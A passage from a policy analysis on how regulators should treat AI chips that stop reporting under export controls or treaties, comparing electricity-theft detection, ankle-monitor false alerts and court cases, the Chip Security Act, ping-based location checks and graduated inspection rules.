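A utility can detect such a wire by measuring the electricity that enters a feeder, the line serving a group of customers, and subtracting what their meters record:

unexplained loss = supply − total of the meters − expected losses in the wires

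Suppose the meters in 100 homes record 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a day, while 1,075 enter the feeder that supplies them. All the figures for meters here are invented. If the wires normally lose 4 per cent of the supply as heat, that accounts for 43 kilowatt-hours and leaves 32 unexplained, about as much as three homes use. If the estimate of normal losses has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the supply, or about 11 kilowatt-hours, the unexplained loss is three standard deviations above zero. On a feeder with 1,000 homes, the same theft would be only about a third of a standard deviation. A utility that wants to catch small thefts therefore has to measure small groups of homes.

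The balance shows that electricity is missing but not who took it. Timing can help. If somebody has altered a meter so that it records half of a home's use, the missing amount each hour will equal the amount that meter records. The utility can estimate a separate factor for every meter:

loss in hour t = wire losses + a₁ × m₁(t) + a₂ × m₂(t) + …

m₁(t) is what the first meter records in hour t, and a₁ is the amount missing for each unit it records. This factor is near zero for unaltered meters and near one for the altered meter. With 100 homes, the utility needs more than 100 hours of readings, or about five days, and in practice considerably more because the readings are noisy and neighbours use power at similar times. The method fails if a home bypasses its meter completely, because the calculation can't match a constant reading of zero with the loss.

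Errors in the utility's records can also look like theft. If the database assigns a home to the wrong feeder, the feeder that actually supplies the home will appear to lose that home's consumption every day, while the other will appear to deliver more than it received. A matching surplus on a neighboring feeder is a good reason to check the records before sending an inspector. Unmetered street lights can also cause an apparent loss, usually at night.

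### Simulated theft and real inspections

Researchers often lack confirmed cases of theft, so they take readings from apparently honest customers and lower some of them by a formula. Testing a method on these altered readings can show whether it recognises that pattern, but not how many accusations would be correct in a real town, where theft is rarer and thieves may behave differently.

Suppose an alarm catches 60 per cent of tampered meters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones:

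| | Simulated test | Real service area |
|---|---|---|
| Meters | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Tampered | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 300 | 600 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1,980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 97% | 23% |

As with the rules for fishing vessels, the share of correct alarms depends on how common cheating is, and half of the customers in the simulated test were thieves. Inspections with a 23 per cent hit rate could still be well worth doing, since random visits would find tampering only 1 per cent of the time, but the alarm alone would not justify cutting off or fining 2,580 customers.

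Inspection results can also be wrong. A customer can remove a bypass before the inspector arrives, which makes a correct alarm look false, and inspectors can overlook a wire hidden in a wall. As with lorries that show a green signal, the utility also has to visit some randomly chosen homes whose meters raised no alarm, or it will never learn about the 400 tampered meters that the alarm missed.

### Shared safeguards and remaining blind spots

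Tachographs and smart meters both record a reason for an interruption as it happens, much as monotonic counters and boot logs record a server's restarts. Both systems also compare the device's readings with an independent measurement, and both need someone to inspect the equipment before an authority punishes its owner. EU law rules out automatic penalties based on remote tachograph readings. For meters, the likely number of false alarms justifies a visit before any penalty.

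The independent measurement protects best when the person under suspicion doesn't control it. A utility owns the meter at the head of the feeder, which the customer usually can't reach. A lorry carries its own motion sensor and satellite receiver, so a driver can interfere with both. For AI chips, a power meter owned by the operator would resemble the satellite receiver, while one owned by the electricity supplier would resemble the feeder meter. The supplier's meter would measure a whole site, however, and could easily miss a few servers.

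## Ankle monitors that lose their signal

Courts, prisons and immigration authorities use ankle monitors to check that people on bail, probation or early release stay where they are supposed to be. Like a tachograph, a monitor can stop providing data through no fault of the person it tracks. An agency that misjudges the cause may jail someone who has done nothing wrong, or fail to notice that a dangerous person has escaped supervision.

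### What sets off an alert

A radio tag shows only whether the wearer is in range of a base station in their home, which is enough to enforce a curfew. A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals and sends it to a monitoring centre over a mobile network, so it needs two working connections.

The Massachusetts Probation Service (2019) described its GPS tags in a brief to the state's highest court. A tag records its position once a minute and uploads the record once an hour. If it has no mobile signal, it stores the positions until it can upload them. Optical fibres in the strap carry a loop of light, and any break in the loop sets off an alert.

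The table gives the triggers in Massachusetts. Some of the causes are inferences.

| Alert | Trigger | Possible innocent cause | Possible deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No satellite position | 20 minutes of movement within an hour without a satellite signal | Working in a warehouse | Wrapping the tag in foil |
| No mobile connection | A missed hourly upload, then 90 more minutes without one | Poor coverage at home | Foil, or letting the battery die |
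| Low battery | About 30 minutes of charge left | Faulty battery or charger | Refusing to charge the tag |
| Strap | A break in the loop of light | Worn strap | Cutting the strap |
| Tamper | Damage to the casing | A hard knock | Prising the casing open |

Foil would block both connections, and a basement might too. The stored positions can help narrow down the cause. If only the mobile connection failed, the tag later uploads a complete track, which can clear the wearer. Stored attestations could similarly help an operator whose network had failed. If the track has a gap, the wearer may have shielded the tag or may just have been underground.

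### How many alerts, and how many mattered

The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems* examined state records for May 2017, when roughly 1,500 people wore GPS tags. The tags produced more than 260,000 alerts, and staff sorted through 81,000 of them by hand. The monitoring centre lost its mobile connection with 895 wearers a total of 56,853 times, or about 64 times each. Lost satellite signals caused 32,766 alerts, half of them serious enough to investigate.

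The Massachusetts State Auditor's *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021) counted 958,384 GPS alerts in the two years to June 2020. The state sorts alerts into three tiers. The most serious tier covers broken straps, damaged casings and entry into forbidden zones, and the next covers flat batteries, missed curfews and lost mobile connections. The lowest tier, mainly technical problems such as lost satellite signals, accounted for 59 per cent of all alerts.

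The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) cites a government-commissioned review's estimate of between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year in England and Wales. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has a reliable count.

| | Wisconsin | Massachusetts | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers at one time | About 1,500 | About 4,200 | 28,700 |
| Alerts per wearer per month | About 170 | About 10 | 1.5 to 9 |
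| Alerts that got closer attention | 31% sorted by hand | 41% in the two more serious tiers | 10–50% reported to officials as possible breaches |

Much of the difference between the two states probably comes from what they count. A Massachusetts tag can lack mobile coverage for up to two and a half hours before anyone gets an alert, while Wisconsin seems to have recorded much shorter losses. The English figures also include radio tags, which have no satellite signal to lose.

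Staff have little time for each alert. If Wisconsin's 96 monitoring staff each worked 160 hours that month, they had about 11 minutes for every alert they sorted by hand. The 64 staff in Massachusetts also handled 605,425 alerts from alcohol-testing devices over the two years, which left them about nine minutes per alert across all devices. That may be enough time to reach a wearer who answers the phone, but not to examine a strap.

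The Massachusetts auditor checked a random sample of 60 of the more serious GPS alerts and concluded that staff had followed procedure. Even if the sample contained no errors, the true error rate could have been almost 5 per cent, or about 19,000 alerts. The auditor also did not test whether the wearers had done anything wrong.

Few agencies know how many alerts were genuine. In England and Wales, software errors cause 3 to 10 per cent of alerts. Officials record an outcome for only 20 to 27 per cent of the possible breaches reported to them, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action". Records show officials acting on between one and seven of every 100 alerts. The others may still have been genuine, because police and probation staff told auditors that they often lacked the capacity to respond promptly.

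A University of Chicago analysis found that more than 80 per cent of alerts in Cook County, which includes Chicago, were bogus, according to Chapman and Frazier's *False alarms*. CBS News reported 477 tamper alerts in one year in Massachusetts. The state confirmed 124 of them, or 26 per cent, as cut bracelets. That count probably left out some cases, since the state issued more strap warrants than that in each year from 2021 to 2023.

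### A wrongful arrest and an ignored alarm

Cody McCormick was living at his grandmother's house in rural Wisconsin in February 2017 when his new ankle tag lost contact with the monitoring centre. According to state records, the cause was poor mobile reception. Police found him where he was supposed to be but still took him to jail for about three days, and he lost his job at his family's restaurant. In January 2018 they briefly jailed him again on suspicion of tampering with the tag, although according to the police report he had shown them that he hadn't.

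His case was not rare. Of the 52 arrest warrants that the Wisconsin centre issued in May 2017, 13 were for people whose equipment was having technical problems at about the same time.

When officials receive too many false alarms, they can also miss a real one. In Colorado, officials took five days to respond to a tamper alert from a parolee who had killed two people, one of them the head of the state's corrections department. The Wisconsin journalists describe this as one of several serious crimes in states with too many alerts to handle. Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* reports that probation officers in Los Angeles County received thousands of false alerts a day and that some officers ignored them. Some people removed their tags, and nobody noticed for a long time.

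Official statistics can also hide long disconnections. England and Wales counted 28,700 people as tagged in March 2026, including some whose devices had been disconnected for 14 days or more. Another 8,900 cases had an active order but no tag, and the prison and probation service was still checking how many of these were clerical errors.

### What the courts required

Police can arrest a wearer after an alert, even if the alert doesn't prove a breach. In Massachusetts, a probation officer needs only probable cause, or reasonable grounds, to believe that the wearer has broken a condition, and can then order custody for up to 72 hours or until the court next sits. The standard court order requires wearers to keep the monitor charged, keep minutes on their phone and leave room for voicemail. In practice, the wearer has to explain the lost signal, sometimes by phone in the middle of the night.

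Judges sometimes challenge the equipment. CBS News reported that Judge Heidi Brieger called a hearing in Lowell, Massachusetts, after people went to jail because of faulty monitors, and said there were "serious problems" with the system. In Cook County, a judge revoked a wearer's bond and sent him back to jail over alleged violations. In WTTW News' *Electronic Monitoring System May Produce False Readings*, the wearer's lawyer said the judge refused to watch videos she had brought showing him at home at the time. The judge could not comment on a pending case.

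Convicting someone of tampering requires much stronger proof. The Register (2013) reported on a British woman whose prosecution collapsed after Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, examined the case for the defence. He pointed to false alarms from the tag's anti-tampering sensors and to unreliable computer systems behind them. He concluded that a technical fault might have caused the alert, which left reasonable doubt.

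Three later defendants were terrorism suspects. The Home Secretary could tag them and impose other restrictions on "reasonable suspicion" alone, but convicting them of tampering required more. According to *Offender tagging 2.0*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, they were acquitted after the Ministry of Justice and its contractor G4S refused to let independent experts examine the evidence. By then, five tampering prosecutions had failed when the defence asked for proof. One of the three men later absconded, so a failed prosecution did not guarantee that the wearer would comply.

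The defence did less well when a case came to trial in 2014. Its experts submitted test reports and a video of someone removing a tag with much less force than the specification required. If a tag comes off that easily, a broken one is weaker evidence of deliberate tampering. But according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Curfew tags* (2014), the judge was not ready to set a precedent that could have thrown the tagging system into chaos. The wearer was later released on other grounds. These accounts come from the defence's expert, and the prosecutors may have had other reasons for dropping the earlier cases.

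The British cases suggest that evidence from a monitoring device is weak if the supplier won't let the other side test it. An inspector who accused a chip operator on the basis of confidential verification software could expect the operator to demand to test the software.

Illinois now requires prosecutors to have proof of intent before charging someone with escaping from electronic monitoring. Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring* reports that prosecutors file fewer such charges and that wearers can dispute common false alerts without going straight to jail. Chicago Appleseed opposes electronic monitoring of people awaiting trial, but the change makes sense even for those who support monitoring, because a lost signal doesn't show whether the wearer meant to escape.

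### The agency's case and the wearer's

Supervising agencies argue that they can't safely assume a fault. After a strap alert, staff don't know whether the tag is still on the wearer's leg until someone checks, and the wearer may be under orders to stay away from a victim. The Massachusetts Probation Service adds that a broken strap or charger may result from tampering or negligence, and that staff can't judge the cause over the phone.

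It also says it resolves hundreds of alerts a day without a warrant. In the first seven months of 2018, its on-call managers issued about 17 warrants a day, around ten of them for GPS tags. At the rate of about 1,300 GPS alerts a day recorded over the following two years, that would be fewer than one warrant per 100 alerts. Failure to charge the tag led to 42.5 per cent of the GPS warrants, strap or tamper alerts to 17 per cent, and lost mobile connections to 6 per cent.

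Even a rare mistake can seriously harm wearers, who may lose a job or a home after a few days in jail. They can't control the mobile coverage where they live. Boston 25 News found that Massachusetts issued warrants over lost connections even when staff had already spoken to the wearer about the problem. Cecelia Klingele, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argues that agencies should investigate without jailing the wearer, if possible, unless there is an immediate risk to the public.

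A spokesman for Wisconsin's corrections department said "there is no such thing" as a false alert, because state law requires continuous tracking and the department detains anyone whose alert it can't resolve. This may be a fair reading of the department's legal duty, but it means the department never counts an alert caused by faulty equipment as an error.

### Steps that reduce false alarms

The simplest step is to wait. One Wisconsin wearer spent three days in jail in 2011 after losing his GPS signal for 17 minutes, according to Wisconsin Watch (2013). Under the Massachusetts rules, 17 minutes would be too short to set off either lost-signal alert. But waiting could give someone who wraps a tag in foil a head start of up to two and a half hours, because the tag can't send any alert without a mobile connection.

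Cook County, by contrast, has cut the time a wearer can spend in the wrong place before committing a "major violation" from 48 hours to three, CBS News Chicago reported in 2026. Absconding was a real problem there, with 8 per cent of the 3,048 people on the county's programme missing in May 2026 (Baichwal, 2026, *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL*). The shorter limit should help the county find absconders sooner, but it will also bring more brief faults before a judge.

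Massachusetts staff respond to an alert in stages. They phone the wearer and any contacts the wearer has given, and can make the tag vibrate. If that doesn't resolve the alert, they can send the wearer to a repair site, make spot checks on a landline or ask the police to visit. They usually seek a warrant only as a last resort, but may do so sooner if the strap is broken and they can't reach a wearer who is under orders to avoid a victim.

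Video calls seem to have made a large difference. The Massachusetts Probation Service's *FY 2024 Annual Report* reports that staff began asking wearers to show them the strap or charger on FaceTime or WhatsApp.

| Warrants | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken strap | 966 | 451 | −53% |
| Failure to charge | 2,264 | 1,280 | −43% |
| Alcohol tests | 1,918 | 1,570 | −18% |
| All types | 6,352 | 4,097 | −35% |

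The number of GPS wearers fell by only about 12 per cent between 2021 and 2024, so a smaller caseload can't explain the drop. The biggest improvement was in strap warrants, where a camera should help most. But the agency compared only one year with the next and didn't report whether staff missed more real removals, so some of the drop could be due to greater leniency.

A second connection can prevent an alert. Massachusetts can give wearers with poor reception a tag on another mobile network, or a two-piece device that can use a landline. Some homes also have a radio beacon that takes over from GPS when the wearer is indoors. For a wearer who works in a warehouse, staff can approve a schedule of expected signal losses, so they no longer have to call the wearer outside every shift.

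Examining the strap is the most direct way to check for tampering. In May 2017, inspections in Wisconsin found no evidence of tampering for 14 strap alerts, each of which could have led to a felony charge. A strap can be examined only if someone recovers it, and in England and Wales contractors collect only about 60 per cent of monitoring equipment when an order ends.

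## Proposed rules for AI chips that stop reporting

Rules for tachographs and ankle monitors set out what may happen after a lost signal. For AI chips, the proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill to stop smugglers from taking exported chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, its sponsor offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), permits four kinds of mechanism:

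- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location checks, which time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- anything else that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are statements by a company, not signed reports from chips. A company that relies on them must keep secure control of its chips, including their disposal. The wording seems to cover repairs only if the company does them itself or directly supervises them, so a chip sent to an outside repair shop could be a weak point.

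The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes. A chip that stopped reporting could therefore keep running, whereas under Petrie's licensing scheme it would halt when its licence expired. On-site audits would cover data centres that have no outside connection. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, emphasises this benefit. Chips at those sites normally do not respond to pings, so a rule about missed pings could not apply to them.

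Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can bring missing chips back for it.

### When a failed check becomes reportable

The bill's duty to report has changed a lot since 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the original version, and Rehman quotes the committee's version.

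| Version | What must be reported | Is the duty certain? | Time allowed to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use | Yes | 180 days |
| March 2026, committee | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering | Yes | One year |
| June 2026, amendment | Same as March | No; the final rule "may" include it | One year |

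The change from credible evidence to a failure to confirm matters most for chips that stop reporting. A dead chip provides no evidence of diversion, so the 2025 wording would probably not have covered it. Under the 2026 wording, a dead chip, a cut cable or a slow reply could each count as a failure to confirm.

Slow replies count because of how a ping-based check works. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server:

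300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 9,000 kilometres away, or it could be in the right place behind a congested network. The slow reply leaves the chip's location unconfirmed but does not show that anything is wrong.

Both 2026 versions allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report. Neither specifies a number of days or how many chips may be silent at once. Both leave the time limit to the Commerce Department's final rule, and the amendment also leaves it to the department to clarify who must report.

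That time limit would largely determine how many reports the department receives. With no allowance for repairs, the hypothetical 100,000-chip site would file about 29 reports a day. If every hardware repair took four days, a limit of one day would still produce about 22 reports a day, and a limit of seven days would produce none. But a seven-day limit would also give a smuggler enough time to take a chip almost anywhere.

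Under the draft, failing to send a required report would violate export law, but a chip going silent would not. After a report, the department could check the chip's location and demand information from the companies involved. It could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory. It would help with silent chips because an inspector needs to know where a chip was before it went silent.

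### The bill's position in December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

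Congress had still not decided by 3 December, when Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group that favours stronger AI safeguards gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

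In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

On 1 December, NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). An auditor could now reasonably ask these providers why an agent has stopped, unless they have only Hopper chips, which the service cannot attest.

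### Georgetown's comparison of location checks

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared ways to locate exported chips in *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise explained the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team considered five methods:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
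- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by satellite signals, by the networks a chip connects to, or by pings

Only two methods, physical inspections and pings, were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on a suspicion, and acknowledges that pings have serious limitations.

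A smuggler has little reason to let a stolen chip answer from the wrong country. Blocking the pings would be safer for the smuggler, because the chip would look broken. How useful pings are therefore depends heavily on what officials do about chips that don't answer.

How suspicious a permanently silent chip is depends on how common smuggling is and how often chips break. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If smugglers took 1 per cent of a million monitored chips in a year, and all 10,000 went silent for good, they would join another 4,000 to 8,000 that broke, at the replacement rates of the Delta supercomputer. More than half of the permanently silent chips would then be smuggled. At the much higher replacement rate of the older Titan supercomputer, the share would be only 11 per cent.

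*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) proposes timed pings as the routine check, with an anomaly leading to a video or on-site inspection. Officials would punish an operator only after an investigation confirmed a violation. Starting with pings makes sense because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget for visits. Avellar warns that someone could fake a video inspection with AI, so a physical visit would be better when the suspicion is serious.

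Avellar's summary does not define an anomaly, but it does mention that chips can't answer pings while they are in transit or in a warehouse. A register would need to record when each chip was due to start reporting, or new chips still in their boxes would look like stolen ones.

### International proposals

Export controls concern chips that leave an approved location. An international agreement would also have to address governments that may want to use their own declared chips in secret. Rahman expects the authorities to notice if many chips stop reporting, but that applies only to sudden losses, so an agreement would still need a rule for smaller ones.

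Under the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, governments could buy permanently broken chips and certify their destruction. Payment would give owners a reason to hand over a dead chip instead of selling it for parts, and the certificate would link a permanent gap in attestations to a destroyed chip.

A dead chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity, so an operator could put a working chip's serial number on a broken one and keep the working chip. An inspector should therefore compare the broken chip with photographs and supplier records made before it failed. If the government that certifies a chip's destruction also runs AI data centres, other countries would have little reason to trust the certificate unless their own inspectors watched.

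In their RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to partial penalties. This gives inspectors options between ignoring a gap in reporting and accusing a country of cheating. The ladder still needs rules for when the inspector may move up a step and how long the operator has to respond. Without them, the operator could spend months on clarification while a secret training run finished.

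### Three possible rules

A law or agreement could treat silence in three ways. A breach rule would make silence a breach in itself, an explanation rule would require the operator to explain it, and a corroboration rule would count it only alongside other evidence.

The breach rule is the simplest to enforce, because an inspector wouldn't have to find the chip or prove intent. Operators would gain nothing by inventing faults and would have a reason to repair their hardware quickly. The draft by Spina and colleagues takes this approach, automatically giving a FAIL to a machine that doesn't report.

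But an honest operator of the 100,000-chip site would break such a rule about 862 times a month, and the penalties could weaken deterrence. If honest operators always received a penalty as large as the one for cheating, deterrence would require a detection probability of 100 per cent under Avenhaus and Zamir's formula, because operators could no longer avoid punishment by being honest.

The explanation rule makes the operator responsible for explaining why a chip stopped reporting, which is fair because the operator has the logs, the staff and the broken parts. An explanation also commits the operator to an account that an inspector can check later. The reporting duty in the Chip Security Act comes closest to this rule.

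The rule's main weakness is that honest operators cannot explain every gap. Lablup and its partners never found the cause of 4 of their 21 failures. At that rate, the hypothetical site would have about 160 unexplained gaps a month. A dishonest operator, meanwhile, could prepare a good explanation for every gap. The rule should therefore accept "cause unknown" as an answer, as long as the operator hands over the records, and treat a refusal to answer much more seriously.

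The corroboration rule gives honest operators the most protection. OFAC's advice on ships that stop broadcasting and the EU's rules on remote tachograph readings follow similar reasoning. But the operator often controls the other evidence, as Iran did at Karaj. If silence never counted by itself, an operator could escape blame by keeping inspectors out. The rule would work only if inspectors had a right to prompt access and a refusal of access counted as evidence.

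The three rules lead to very different results in practice:

| Case | Breach rule | Explanation rule | Corroboration rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dead server | Penalty for an ordinary failure | A repair record should be enough | No action unless a spot check finds a problem |
| 500 servers lost in a power fault | 4,000 silent chips, so up to 4,000 breaches from one fault | One explanation for the fault, and more for any server that stays silent | No action if independent records confirm the fault |
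| Steady unexplained excess | Penalty for every extra gap, whatever its cause | A plausible reason for each gap but none for the total | No action unless inspectors can look for evidence |

### A tolerance in chip-days

Any of these rules could include a tolerance, and a fixed number of days would suit the three cases badly. One alternative is to limit the computing that unexplained silence could hide. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 29,000 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' treaty, so 29,000 chips could do it in a day. If the inspector allowed a tenth of this, or 2,900 chip-days, before demanding answers, the three cases would reach the limit at very different times:

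| Case | Average number of silent chips | Time to reach 2,900 chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| One dead server | 8 | About a year |
| 500 servers lost in a power fault | 4,000 | 17 hours |
| 118 extra gaps a month, each silencing eight chips for four days | 126 | 23 days |

The limit could apply only to unexplained silence. Ordinary repairs at the site keep about 718 chips silent at any time, which would use up the allowance in four days. The inspector would need a separate limit for chips that never return, since even one dead server could hide the theft of eight chips.

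### One dead server

When a single server fails, the best evidence is usually the returned part. Most failures affect one component, so an honest operator should be able to produce the failed part and the GPUs that still work. Staff can move those GPUs to another server to answer a fresh challenge. The supplier's repair record should match the failed part's serial number and fault.

A power meter on the rack would help less. A reading of zero rules out secret work in that rack position, but the meter would also read zero if someone had removed the server. A network tap, a device that copies or records the traffic on a cable, has the same limitation. A camera covering the rack or the exit could show whether the server left. Staff interviews would rarely help, since about 22 servers a day need hardware repairs at this site and a technician may not remember a particular one.

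The explanation rule suits this case best. Eight H100s used in secret for a year could perform about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit in the proposed treaty. The inspector could therefore accept most repair records and check a random sample in person.

### 500 servers lost in a power fault

A large outage should leave evidence outside the operator's control. If the 500 servers were busy and used 8 kilowatts each, the site's demand would fall by 4 megawatts, or about 4 per cent. The electricity supplier's meter should show the drop when the attestations stopped. If it didn't, the operator's account would be hard to believe.

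The meter can't show who caused the outage, because switching off a circuit breaker would have the same effect. The supplier's records should confirm a fault in the public grid. For a fault inside the building, a damaged breaker and an electrician's report would be better evidence.

Network taps can show whether traffic from the 500 servers also stopped. If it continued, the servers still had power and something was blocking only their attestations. Staff interviews are more useful here than for one dead server because many people would have seen an outage of this size. An inspector could question them separately and compare the times they give for the outage.

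The operator could still take advantage of a genuine fault. Suppose 480 servers return within a day of a sudden power loss and 20 do not. The power loss may have broken those 20, or the operator may have used it as an excuse to remove their 160 chips. Evidence of the outage doesn't show why these 20 stayed offline, so the inspector should ask separately for their failed parts and repair records. Cameras could show whether anyone carried equipment out, if they have their own power supply and keep recording during the outage.

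### A steady unexplained excess

The hardest case is a site that averages 980 gaps a month for six months when the inspector expects 862. Each gap may look ordinary, and no single event needs explaining. If the honest failure rate varies by 20 per cent from month to month, about one honest site in twenty would average that many gaps by chance. An inspector whose baseline is 14 per cent too low would see the same excess at every honest site.

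Independent counts of repairs and returned parts are the most useful evidence, because they should usually have risen along with the gaps in reporting if hardware faults were the cause. Rack meters and network taps can reveal a server secretly running on site, but not one moved elsewhere.

Cameras would produce far too much footage to watch, but the inspector could review the footage from a few randomly chosen gaps. Staff interviews might be more productive, because technicians who knew of invented repairs might say so if the law protected them from retaliation.

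The ladder from Baker and colleagues is particularly useful for this kind of case:

1. **Clarification.** The inspector asks what changed when the excess began, such as a new driver or a heavier workload.
2. **Focused investigation.** The inspector chooses gaps at random and asks for the records and parts for each.
3. **More intrusive checks.** If many of those gaps remain unexplained, the inspector installs rack meters and network taps in the halls with the largest excess.
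4. **Precautionary pause.** The operator stops using the suspect servers, under seal, until the inspector has examined them.
5. **Partial penalties.** If the operator refuses access or keeps giving false explanations, the inspector imposes a smaller penalty than it would for proven diversion, such as a lower limit on future gaps.

A pause should cover as few chips as possible. Stopping the whole site for one day would lose 100,000 chip-days of computing, about 26 times the amount that the extra gaps could hide in a month. That would be hard to justify when an honest site has a one in twenty chance of producing the same excess.
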